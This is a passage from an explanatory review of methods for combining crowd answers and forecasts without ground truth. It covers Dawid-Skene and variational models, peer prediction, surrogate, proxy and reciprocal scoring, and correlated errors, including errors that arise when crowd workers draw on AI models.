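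They then used three sets of answers from Mechanical Turk. In the *bluebird* dataset, 39 workers each labeled the same 108 images as showing either an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak, two similar blue birds. Every method that gave each worker a single reliability did poorly on this dataset. Versions that gave each worker two reliabilities, one for images of each species, did much better and performed as well as a considerably more complicated model from earlier work.

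Liu and colleagues suspect that the non-experts recognised most buntings but also took many grosbeaks for buntings. A single reliability number per worker can't capture this difference. Suppose that workers answer "bunting" for 90% of buntings and 60% of grosbeaks, that the two birds are equally common, and that six out of ten workers say "bunting" about an image. Each worker's reliability is then 0.65, and a model with only this number gives odds of about 3.4 to 1 for "bunting". But a vote for "bunting" should multiply the odds by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while a vote for "grosbeak" should multiply them the other way by 0.4/0.1 = 4. A model with both numbers therefore gives odds of about 22 to 1 for "grosbeak" from the same ten votes. The Karger-Oh-Shah algorithm can't benefit from this correction, because giving it two numbers per worker produces the same algorithm.

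The other two datasets concern language. In *rte*, 164 workers judged whether one text implied another, for 800 pairs of texts, and in *temp*, 76 workers judged which of two events happened first, for 462 pairs of events. Belief propagation, mean field and expectation-maximisation did about equally well on both, whether they used one number or two to describe each worker, and roughly matched a specialised earlier algorithm. Karger-Oh-Shah did surprisingly poorly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to loops in the network of items and workers, while Ok and colleagues say *temp* had too few answers per item and fell below the threshold.

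### Numerical answers and neural networks

For numerical answers, such as a person's age, the variance of a worker's errors takes the place of reliability. The standard method weights each answer by 1 divided by the worker's variance, re-estimates the variances from the distances between the answers and the weighted averages, and repeats. These estimates can also get stuck, because a worker with a small estimated variance pulls the averages towards their own answers, which makes the variance look smaller still. Cai, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourcing Predictions*, often saw the fit to the answers improve while the labels got worse. Their variational version tracks how uncertain each label is and adds this uncertainty to the workers' variances, which counteracts the shrinking.

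Cai and colleagues also built a version that allows workers' errors to be correlated, and it was the most accurate overall at estimating ages from 1,002 photographs. Before the test, however, they shifted all the guesses so that their average equalled the average true age. This removed any general tendency to guess too old or too young, but it requires knowing the true ages.

A neural network can supply a prior probability for each item's label, as Raykar and colleagues' classifier does. Kim and colleagues alternate between inferring the labels, by mean field or belief propagation, and training the network on them. Because a network can give a wrong label a high probability, especially early in training, they cap the probability it can give any label. On 1,000 photographs of scenes in eight categories, labelled by 59 Mechanical Turk workers, majority vote recovered 77.2% of the correct labels,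 compared with 80.9% for the mean-field version and 81.0% for belief propagation. On new photographs, networks trained with either variational method were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a network trained on majority votes.

### How much better than majority vote?

Papers that propose a new algorithm tend to report that it outperforms existing ones. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 existing methods on the same five datasets and found that none was best on all of them. Two of the datasets had yes-or-no questions. One asked whether each of 1,000 tweets was positive about a company, with 20 answers per tweet. The other asked whether 8,315 pairs of product descriptions referred to the same product, with three answers per pair. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

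| Method | Tweets | Products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 89.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 96.0 | 93.7 |
| Karger-Oh-Shah | 93.8 | 89.6 |
| Mean field | 96.0 | 83.9 |
| Belief propagation | 96.0 | 64.6 |

The variational methods do as well as any on the tweets but badly on the products. Only about 12% of the product pairs really matched, so answering "different" every time would be right for about 88% of them. The scores that Zheng and colleagues report imply that belief propagation wrongly labeled about a third of all the pairs as the same product. The researchers suggest that the variational methods misjudged the workers. The methods' assumption that both answers are equally common may also have contributed. The Dawid-Skene model doesn't make this assumption, because it estimates how common each answer is.

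Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out when a more elaborate method could improve on majority vote. Suppose an odd number of workers choose between two answers, and all have the same error rate, below one half, whichever answer is correct. Majority vote then gives the best possible label for every item if and only if each of the two answers is correct for a share of items larger than the error rate. In the product data, the average worker was wrong 21% of the time and only 12% of pairs matched, so the condition would fail even if the workers were all alike. If two workers with that error rate said "same" and one said "different", the odds of a match would be (0.12/0.88) × (0.79/0.21), or about 0.5 to 1, so "different" would be the better label.

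A method can gain more when workers differ, but only if it estimates the differences well. In Zheng and colleagues' third dataset, workers chose one of four grades for how relevant a document was to a topic. Dawid-Skene labelled 61.3% correctly, compared with 54.2% for majority vote and 45.3% for one method that weights workers by estimated quality. On the fourth dataset, where workers gave websites age ratings, every method scored between 35% and 37%. On the fifth, where workers rated emotions from −100 to 100, the plain average beat every weighted method. Modelling the difficulty of items brought no clear benefit and took far longer to compute.

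Zheng and colleagues recommend majority vote as a simple method when each item has about 20 answers, and Dawid-Skene for better results with little overhead. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) also uses majority vote, citing earlier studies in which it beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators.

A few percentage points of label accuracy can also make little difference to a model trained on the labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained classifiers on simulated crowd votes and scored them from 0 to 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. One type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher when trained on Dawid-Skene labels than on majority-vote labels. For a simpler type, the difference was less than a point, because the classifier's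 own limits reduced its score more than label errors did.

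## How can forecasts be combined and scored before outcomes are known?

Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The simplest rules for combining these probabilities treat every forecaster alike. Better rules give more weight to good forecasters, but until some outcomes are known, the only evidence about who is good comes from the other forecasts.

### The mean, the median and the logit mean

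Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 60%. The mean is 15%, at least three times what four of the five believe. The median is 5%, and would still be 5% if the last person had said 99%. Ignoring an outlier is sensible if that person misread the question, but not if they know something the others don't.

Mean forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, partly because different people have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% for an event, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, getting (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, or 84%. The mean of the two forecasts is still 70%.

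The *logit mean* pushes the combined forecast away from 50%. It averages the forecasters' log-odds, multiplies the average by a factor α, and converts the result q back into a probability:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = (α/N) × Σⱼ ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)),

where p₁, …, p_N are the N forecasts. If all the forecasters have the same evidence, α should be 1. If their evidence is independent and the event starts at 50%, α should be N, which adds up the log-odds. Real forecasters read much of the same news, so the right value usually lies in between, and a common choice is 2. For the five forecasts above, this gives 0.6%.

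Pushing a forecast away from 50% risks a worse score if the crowd is wrong. If everyone says 70%, the logit mean with α = 2 is 84%. The Brier score then improves from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than 77% of the time.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, compared these rules on 14 sets of human forecasts. The logit mean beat the mean on all seven sets from forecasting tournaments, where the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions. The mean did better on all of the other seven, where the majority was right on only 58% to 76%. The median always ranked between the two. Choosing the best rule would therefore require knowing how accurate the crowd is.

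### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* scores workers without ground truth, using how their answers relate to other workers' answers. Researchers first developed it to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. Paying for simple agreement would not work, because people who all answer "no" to everything agree perfectly. Many peer-prediction rules therefore reward only agreement beyond what chance would produce.

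One such rule, *correlated agreement*, compares how often two workers give each combination of answers with how often they would by chance. The earlier pair of workers are right 90% and 80% of the time and agree on 74% of questions. If each says "yes" to half of the questions, both say "yes" on 37%, compared with 25% if their answers were unrelated. Each of the four combinations differs from chance by 0.12, and the score is the sum of these differences, 0.48. This is also the product of how much more often each worker is right than wrong, 0.8 and 0.6. Someone who always says "yes" scores zero, because their answers match another worker's exactly as often as chance predicts.

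These rules assume that questions are independent, and similar in that forecasters' information is related to the truth in the same way on every question. They also assume that forecasters' information is conditionally independent given the outcome. Statistical models such as Dawid and Skene's need similar conditions, but they also specify the form that workers' errors take. Wang and colleagues show that, under these two assumptions and with enough questions and forecasters, several peer-prediction rules rank forecasters by some measure of how informative they are.

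A forecaster can be informative without being accurate. Someone who always gives the opposite of the right answer is perfectly informative, and correlated agreement scores them as highly as someone who is always right. The ranking is therefore useful only if forecasters do better than guessing.

Most peer-prediction schemes also have a problem with incentives. Honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, but people may settle on some other strategy. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) cites experiments in which participants reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one.

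### Surrogate scoring rules

Liu and Chen wanted a score that would equal a forecaster's true score on average, although nobody knows the outcome. Their method replaces the outcome with a noisy stand-in taken from another forecaster. One picks another person at random and draws "yes" with the probability that this person gave. The stand-in z is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and it has two error rates:

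- e₀ is the probability that z = 1 when the event does not happen.
- e₁ is the probability that z = 0 when the event happens.

Scoring forecasts directly against z would reward people for misreporting their beliefs. If e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.3, someone who believes an event has probability p expects z to be 1 with probability 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Someone who believes the probability is 80% would therefore get the best expected score by reporting 60%.

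The correction comes from two equations. Let S(f, 1) and S(f, 0) be the true scores of a forecast f when the event happens and when it doesn't. We want new scores R(f, 1) and R(f, 0), which depend on z instead, to have the right average in both cases:

(1 − e₁) × R(f, 1) + e₁ × R(f, 0) = S(f, 1),

e₀ × R(f, 1) + (1 − e₀) × R(f, 0) = S(f, 0).

Solving them gives the *surrogate scoring rule*:

R(f, 1) = [(1 − e₀) × S(f, 1) − e₁ × S(f, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁),

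R(f, 0) = [(1 − e₁) × S(f, 0) − e₀ × S(f, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

Take a forecast of 0.8, and let the score be minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. The true score is −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. With the same error rates as before, the corrected scores are

R(0.8, 1) = [0.8 × (−0.04) − 0.3 × (−0.64)] / 0.5 = 0.32,

R(0.8, 0) = [0.7 × (−0.64) − 0.2 × (−0.04)] / 0.5 = −0.88.

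If the event happens, z is 1 with probability 0.7, and the average is 0.7 × 0.32 + 0.3 × (−0.88) = −0.04, the true score. If the event doesn't happen, z is 1 with probability 0.2, and the average is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × (−0.88) = −0.64, again the true score.

A score of 0.32 is better than a perfect forecast could earn against the real outcome, so a single surrogate score means little. The two possible surrogate scores are 1.2 apart, twice as far apart as the true scores, because the correction divides by 1 − e₀ − e₁. If both error rates were 0.45, the surrogate scores would be 6 apart. When the error rates add up to 1, the stand-in gives no information about the real outcome, and the formula divides by zero.

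The error rates themselves come from agreement among forecasters. For each question, one draws stand-ins from three different people and records how often the first is "yes", how often the first two are both "yes", and how often all three are. Call these frequencies c₁, c₂ and c₃. If a share π of the events happen, then

c₁ = π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀,

c₂ = π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²,

c₃ = π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

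The squares and cubes are correct only if forecasters' errors are conditionally independent. If the frequencies are 0.40, 0.22 and 0.142, one solution is π = 0.4, e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.3. The other is π = 0.6, e₀ = 0.7 and e₁ = 0.8, which describes a crowd that is usually wrong. The same kind of flipped solution arises when estimating workers' reliabilities. Liu and Chen point out that knowing whether more than half of the events happen is enough to choose between the two. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the error rates add up to less than 1, so that the crowd does better than chance.

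### Proxy scoring rules

A *proxy scoring rule* scores a forecast directly against another probability, as ForecastBench does with the crowd's forecast on unresolved questions. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, introduced the idea for questions that take too long to resolve. If f is the forecast and t is the proxy, the expected penalty is

E[(f − t)²] = (f − E[t])² + Var(t).

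Only the first term depends on the forecast, so a forecaster does best by reporting the proxy's average value. The rule therefore rewards honesty only if the proxy is *unbiased*, meaning it equals the true probability on average. If the true probability is 90% but the proxy averages 80%, a forecaster who knows the true probability still scores best by reporting 80%. A surrogate scoring rule corrects for the errors in its stand-in, but a proxy scoring rule does not.

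A good proxy can be more useful than the actual outcome for comparing forecasters on a few questions. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and two people forecast 70% and 60%. The second is the worse forecaster but gets the better Brier score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The first forecaster gets the better score against any proxy above 65%.

Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scoring on a year of data from the Good Judgment Project, in which people forecast geopolitical events for the US intelligence community. The data contained 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions. Their proxy for each outcome was the mean forecast, moved further from 50%. Proxy scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes did.

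### Fourteen datasets

Wang, Liu and Chen used peer scores to decide whose forecasts to combine. Of their 14 datasets, four came from the Good Judgment Project and three from a 2018 tournament called the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The other seven came from MIT researchers who studied questions that the majority was likely to get wrong, on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Each dataset had between 50 and 122 yes-or-no questions and between 20 and 3,086 forecasters. For the tournaments, Wang and colleagues used only each person's last forecast on a question.

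Their procedure had three steps:

1. Give every forecaster a peer score, using one of five rules, which included correlated agreement, surrogate scoring and proxy scoring.
2. For each question, select the highest-scoring people who answered it. The number selected was 10 or a tenth of all forecasters in the dataset, whichever was larger.
3. Take the mean or the logit mean of the selected forecasts.

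They compared the results with the plain mean, the plain logit mean and mean-field variational inference with two reliabilities per person. (They also tried minimal pivoting, which uses people's predictions of each other's answers, on the seven MIT datasets.) Their Brier scores are twice the usual size, so they range from 0 to 2, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The table shows six of the datasets. In the last column, people were selected by their surrogate scores.

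| Dataset | Majority right | Mean | Logit mean | Variational inference | Mean of top forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good Judgment 4 | 96% | 0.151 | 0.065 | 0.085 | 0.063 |
| Hybrid 1 | 88% | 0.212 | 0.136 | 0.306 | 0.164 |
| MIT 1b | 76% | 0.347 | 0.433 | 0.037 | 0.116 |
| MIT 1c | 74% | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.000 | 0.114 |
| MIT 2 | 61% | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 0.474 |
| MIT 4a | 62% | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.733 | 0.522 |
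| Average of all 14 | | 0.290 | 0.317 | 0.315 | 0.225 |

Variational inference was almost perfect on two datasets and worse than always forecasting 50% on four, two of which are in the table. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how well each dataset fits the model's assumptions. Mean field's overconfidence made the differences larger, because a forecast close to 0 or 1 scores about 0 if it is right and about 2 if it is wrong. Its score of 0.841 on one dataset therefore means that it was confidently wrong on roughly 42% of the questions. A majority vote stated with complete certainty would have scored 0.78 on the same dataset, and 0.76 on MIT 4a, where variational inference scored 0.733. So its labels were about as accurate as the majority's on these two datasets, and its poor scores came mostly from treating those labels as certain.

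Peer scores had a milder effect because they only determined whose forecasts to use. Even a poor selection of ten or more forecasts rarely has a mean close to 0 or 1 unless the forecasters agree. The five methods that took the mean of the selected forecasts had average scores of 0.221 to 0.230 across the 14 datasets, and none scored worse than 0.536 on any dataset. The five that took the logit mean averaged 0.244 to 0.266. The choice of peer-scoring rule made no significant difference.

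Selecting by peer score found better forecasters. The top 5% had an average true Brier score of about 0.30, compared with 0.45 for all forecasters. On one Good Judgment dataset, selecting people by peer score worked as well as selecting them by true score. This is somewhat surprising because some participants in that project discussed the questions in teams, which violates conditional independence.

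However, most of the methods' advantage came from the MIT datasets. On the seven tournament datasets alone, the plain logit mean averaged 0.108, slightly better than the 0.115 to 0.123 of the methods that took the mean of the top forecasters. The gains were smallest in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where people made fewer than 40 forecasts each, which Wang and colleagues suspect was too few to judge the forecasters. They also advise caution with these methods when forecasters discuss questions with each other or are machines trained on similar data with similar methods.

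### Replication Markets

In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme to rate the credibility of about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The programme could afford only about 250 replications, which test a paper by repeating its study with new data. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that asked crowds to forecast which findings would replicate. Most of these forecasts would never be checked, and results for the others would take about a year.

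The project combined surveys with a market. In each monthly round, participants had one week to give their own probabilities and then two weeks to bet on the claims. To keep people from betting only on claims that seemed likely to be tested, the organisers planned to scale up the payoffs. If a claim has a 5% chance of being selected for testing, a winning bet pays 20 times as much when the claim is selected and nothing otherwise. This makes the expected payoff the same as if every claim were tested.

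The organisers used surrogate scores to reward the survey answers without waiting for results. They divided each month's claims into 30 batches, ranked participants within each batch by surrogate score, and gave prizes to the best. Liu and colleagues report that participation rose after the prizes began.

It is less clear that the prizes went to the best forecasters, because a score that is right on average can still rank forecasters wrongly over a few claims. A round of 300 claims has about ten claims per batch. With the error rates from the earlier example, chance alone would typically shift the average of ten surrogate scores by about 0.16. In Wang and colleagues' datasets, the gap between the top 5% and the average forecaster is about half that, or 0.075 on the usual Brier scale.

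In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) studied this problem for students who grade each other's work. They tested a range of peer-prediction rules on simulated classes and real grading data, and most were poor at measuring how well an individual student had graded. The rules that measured grading quality best were also the easiest to manipulate. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some rules both better at measuring quality and harder to manipulate.

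Liu and colleagues cite earlier markets as evidence that the crowd's forecasts were accurate. Those markets covered 104 studies that other researchers then repeated, and they predicted the result correctly 73% of the time. In the new project, survey answers weighted by surrogate score agreed closely with market prices, but this is weaker evidence because the surveys and the market drew on the same pool of participants.

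### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions can never be resolved, such as how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2021 under a policy that the government did not adopt. For such questions, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method of the same name, which divides forecasters with strong track records into two teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize is larger when the squared distance from that median is smaller. A forecaster who expects the other team to work carefully should therefore do the same work and report the result.

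Karger and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this argument with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. A lazy guess gives 0, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Agreeing on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, because anyone who deviates loses the prize. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects such modelling to lead to the same answer, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

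Those conditions reward careful work, but they don't guarantee accurate forecasts. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic will score better by copying their optimism, and one who has found an obscure article will score better by ignoring it unless the other team is likely to have found it too. Karger and colleagues answer that proven forecasters have little bias and that large teams miss little information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping team membership anonymous so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate their answers.

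The researchers tested the method on questions whose outcomes later became known. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 online recruits to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in an earlier tournament. In the control group, the prizes were random.

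The researchers measured errors in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower scores are better. The median participant scored −0.53 when rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The superforecasters' median was −0.87. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges that people gave around their best guesses, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewards for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61). That measure is hard to interpret because it penalises any range, even one that reflects real uncertainty.

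The experiment shows that predicting experts' forecasts can motivate people as well as predicting events does. But the questions resolved within a month, and the panel whose forecasts participants predicted had a proven record on such questions, which nobody has for events a century away.

Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters to estimate US deaths from COVID-19 under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams' forecasts converged, and the researchers judge that the resulting policy recommendations held up in hindsight. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range questions about threats to humanity. On these questions, agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they are right, because the prize rewards agreement.

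## What happens when workers make the same mistakes?

The simplest cause of correlated errors is that some items are harder than others. Suppose half of all tumours are obvious and half are faint, and each worker finds 95% of the obvious ones and 55% of the faint ones. Each worker then misses 25% of tumours overall. If workers err independently within each group, two workers both miss 10.25% of all tumours, nearly all of them faint, compared with 6.25% if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is (0.1025 − 0.0625)/(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.21, where 0 is the value for independent workers and 1 is the value for workers who always err together.

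Shared instructions can also lead workers to make the same mistake. If the guidelines don't specify whether a harmless cyst counts as a tumour, everyone who interprets them in the same wrong way will mislabel the same images. Workers may also repeat an error from a shared source. Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2013), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory*, give the example of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs that spread across the internet. They also model schemes that tie each worker's pay to a partner's performance, and find that accuracy falls as the correlation between workers rises.

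Some workers copy each other, or one person may run several accounts. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that 41% of their participants on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordination. They found no such addresses among their participants on Prolific, a rival platform popular with academics.

Many forecasting websites display the crowd's current forecast, so forecasters can influence each other without meaning to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites experiments by Lorenz and colleagues as evidence that seeing other people's estimates can make a crowd's estimates less diverse and the combined estimate less accurate.

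### The effective number of votes

Suppose k workers each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two workers' errors is c. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)c).

For n independent workers it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent workers whose average would be equally precise:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)c).

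Ten workers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent workers. As the crowd grows, this effective number approaches 1/c, where c is the correlation, so a crowd with a correlation of 0.2 can never count as more than 5 independent workers, however large it is.

| Workers | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
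| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |

Spiro, citing earlier work by Mannes and colleagues, says the correlation between human forecasters' errors typically ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a large crowd much less accurate. If the errors of Galton's 787 visitors had been correlated at 0.1, their mean would have been about as accurate as that of ten people with independent errors, and would typically have missed the ox's weight by about 20 pounds instead of 2.

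The formula applies to averages and can be badly wrong for majority votes. Suppose one crowd consists of the workers who find 95% of obvious tumours and 55% of faint ones. In a second crowd, workers find 85% of the tumours in one group, which contains four fifths of all tumours, and 35% of the rest. Both kinds of worker find 75% overall, and in both crowds the errors have a correlation of 0.21. By the formula, either crowd is equivalent to about five independent workers, who would find 90% of tumours by majority vote. But if the crowds were very large, the first crowd's majority would find every tumour, because more than half of its workers find each kind. The second crowd's majority would find only 80%, because it would miss every tumour outside the larger group.

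The formula also ignores systematic bias. For forecasts, correlated errors don't always mean that someone made a mistake. If two people rightly give an event a 70% chance, they will both be off by the same amount as each other, whether or not it happens.

### Workers who consult the same AI model

Suppose each worker takes an answer from the same AI model with probability s, and otherwise answers independently and about as accurately as the model. The correlation between two workers' errors is then s², because their errors are linked only when both use the model, which happens with probability s². Errors therefore stay nearly independent when workers rarely use the model, but become strongly correlated when they use it for nearly every answer.

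The best measurement so far found very little AI use in submissions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the chat histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions they made on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of these people had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they used it for only 1% of the submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those. At a rate of 1%, s² is 0.0001. The true rate may be higher, since three quarters of these people also used other AI services more than once a month. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the kinds of response that evaluators usually combine.

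The problem can be much worse on other platforms and tasks. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They suspected that 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk had used AI. If 84% of answers came from one model, the correlation would be 0.70, and ten workers would count as only 1.4 independent ones.

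That is probably too pessimistic for multiple-choice questions. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered a reading-comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else, although the leading chatbots all got it right. Xu and Malkin think that many of them used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly.

Suspected AI users wrote answers that were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the other participants. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist. In a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds had seen AI use, and 14 of those 44 had noticed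 that different workers' answers were very similar.

Asking people not to use AI may be enough on a good platform. When Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 participants on Prolific, they suspected none of them of using it. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead, and 29% of the responses were useless, with answers such as "yes" to open questions.

Some studies deliberately show workers a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had groups of five people choose themes for 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Without suggestions, the groups unanimously chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, they unanimously chose 38%.

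The suggestions also changed how accurate GPT-4 appeared to be. Its answers were compared with people's majority votes on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when those people worked without help and 0.79 when they had read its suggestions. Some of the increase could be real, if the suggestions pointed out themes that people had overlooked. But an evaluator who sees only the second score can't tell how much of it comes from people repeating GPT-4's answers.

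*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports a smaller effect for people labelling videos. Those who saw AI suggestions agreed with each other more than those who didn't (0.67 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), but were hardly any closer to the consensus of all the annotators (0.64 against 0.63).

Spiro tested whether AI had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of language models, but no more than one would expect from both moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying on ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence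 about forecasters today.

### How copying distorts reliability estimates

Dependence also misleads the methods that estimate reliability from agreement. Suppose workers 1 and 2 copy each other and are right 70% of the time, while worker 3 works independently and is right 80% of the time. Workers 1 and 2 agree on every item. Each of them agrees with worker 3 on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of items. In terms of the workers' edges over guessing, the agreement equations become

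e₁e₂ = 1, e₁e₃ = 0.24, e₂e₃ = 0.24.

The solution is e₁ = e₂ = 1 and e₃ = 0.24, which means estimated reliabilities of 100% for the copiers and 62% for worker 3. Worker 3 therefore appears to be the least reliable worker, despite being the most reliable. A weighted vote will always follow the copiers and be right 70% of the time, although worker 3 alone would be right 80%. Collecting more items makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong reliabilities.

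Partial copying can have the same effect. If worker 2 copies worker 1 on half of the items and otherwise works independently, the accuracy estimates are 88% for workers 1 and 2 and 66% for worker 3. Copying on just 10% of items is enough to rank workers 1 and 2 above worker 3.

Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, use the same agreement equation to track how the accuracy of labelling rules changes over time. They point out that rules can agree because they are accurate or because they decide in similar ways. The equation accounts for all agreement by the rules' accuracy or inaccuracy.

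### Models that allow for dependence

Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, introduced enhanced Bayesian classifier combination, or EBCC. This model divides items that share a correct answer into subtypes, such as obvious and faint tumours, and gives every worker separate answer probabilities for each subtype. It assumes that workers' answers are independent of one another only within a subtype. Because the subtypes are unknown, EBCC uses mean-field variational inference to infer them along with the labels. On 17 real datasets, it was more accurate on average than the established methods the paper compared it with.

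Subtypes can also represent copying, for example by separating the items that both copiers get right from those that both get wrong. But the answers alone don't show which correct answer a subtype belongs to. If the copiers say "tumour" and worker 3 says "no tumour", worker 3 may have missed a tumour, or the copiers may be wrong. Moving the subtype from one correct answer to the other doesn't change the probability of the observed answers. The result therefore depends on the prior or the starting point, and a starting point based on majority vote favours the copiers.

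*Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve earlier methods, of which only EBCC models correlation between workers. The paper's own method, a neural network that learns from the links between workers and items, also models this correlation, but it needs items with verified answers to train on.

*Max-MIG* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the items themselves as a second source of evidence. It jointly trains a classifier whose only input is the items and a weighted vote whose only input is the workers' answers. Training rewards the two for agreeing about the same item and penalises them for agreeing across different items, so giving the same answer every time has no benefit.

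Max-MIG assumes that, once the correct answer is known, an item's data don't help predict how workers will answer. Workers can then copy each other freely, but the guarantee also requires a group of independent workers whose answers contain all the crowd's information about the truth. Nobody needs to know who these workers are. In the copying example, worker 3 and either copier form such a group. Hard items violate the main assumption, because the faintness that makes workers miss a tumour is visible in the scan. The classifier can therefore learn to miss faint tumours too, and training will reward it for agreeing with the workers.

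### Testing for independence

An evaluator could first test whether the workers' errors are independent. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proposes two tests that need no answer key. The first takes three workers, assumes that their errors are independent, and solves for the share of items with each correct answer. In a sample of 100 scans, the number with tumours must be a whole number, so if the solution contains a square root that doesn't simplify, the errors in that sample were correlated. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues admit that the test has limited practical use, since real samples nearly always contain some correlation. Even workers whose errors are independent will show a little by chance.

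The second test uses four workers and solves the equations for every group of three. Suppose the copying example gains a fourth worker who is also independent and right 80% of the time. The group with both copiers and worker 3 still gives worker 3 a reliability of 62%, but the groups with only one copier give 80%, and this inconsistency shows that some of the workers are not independent.

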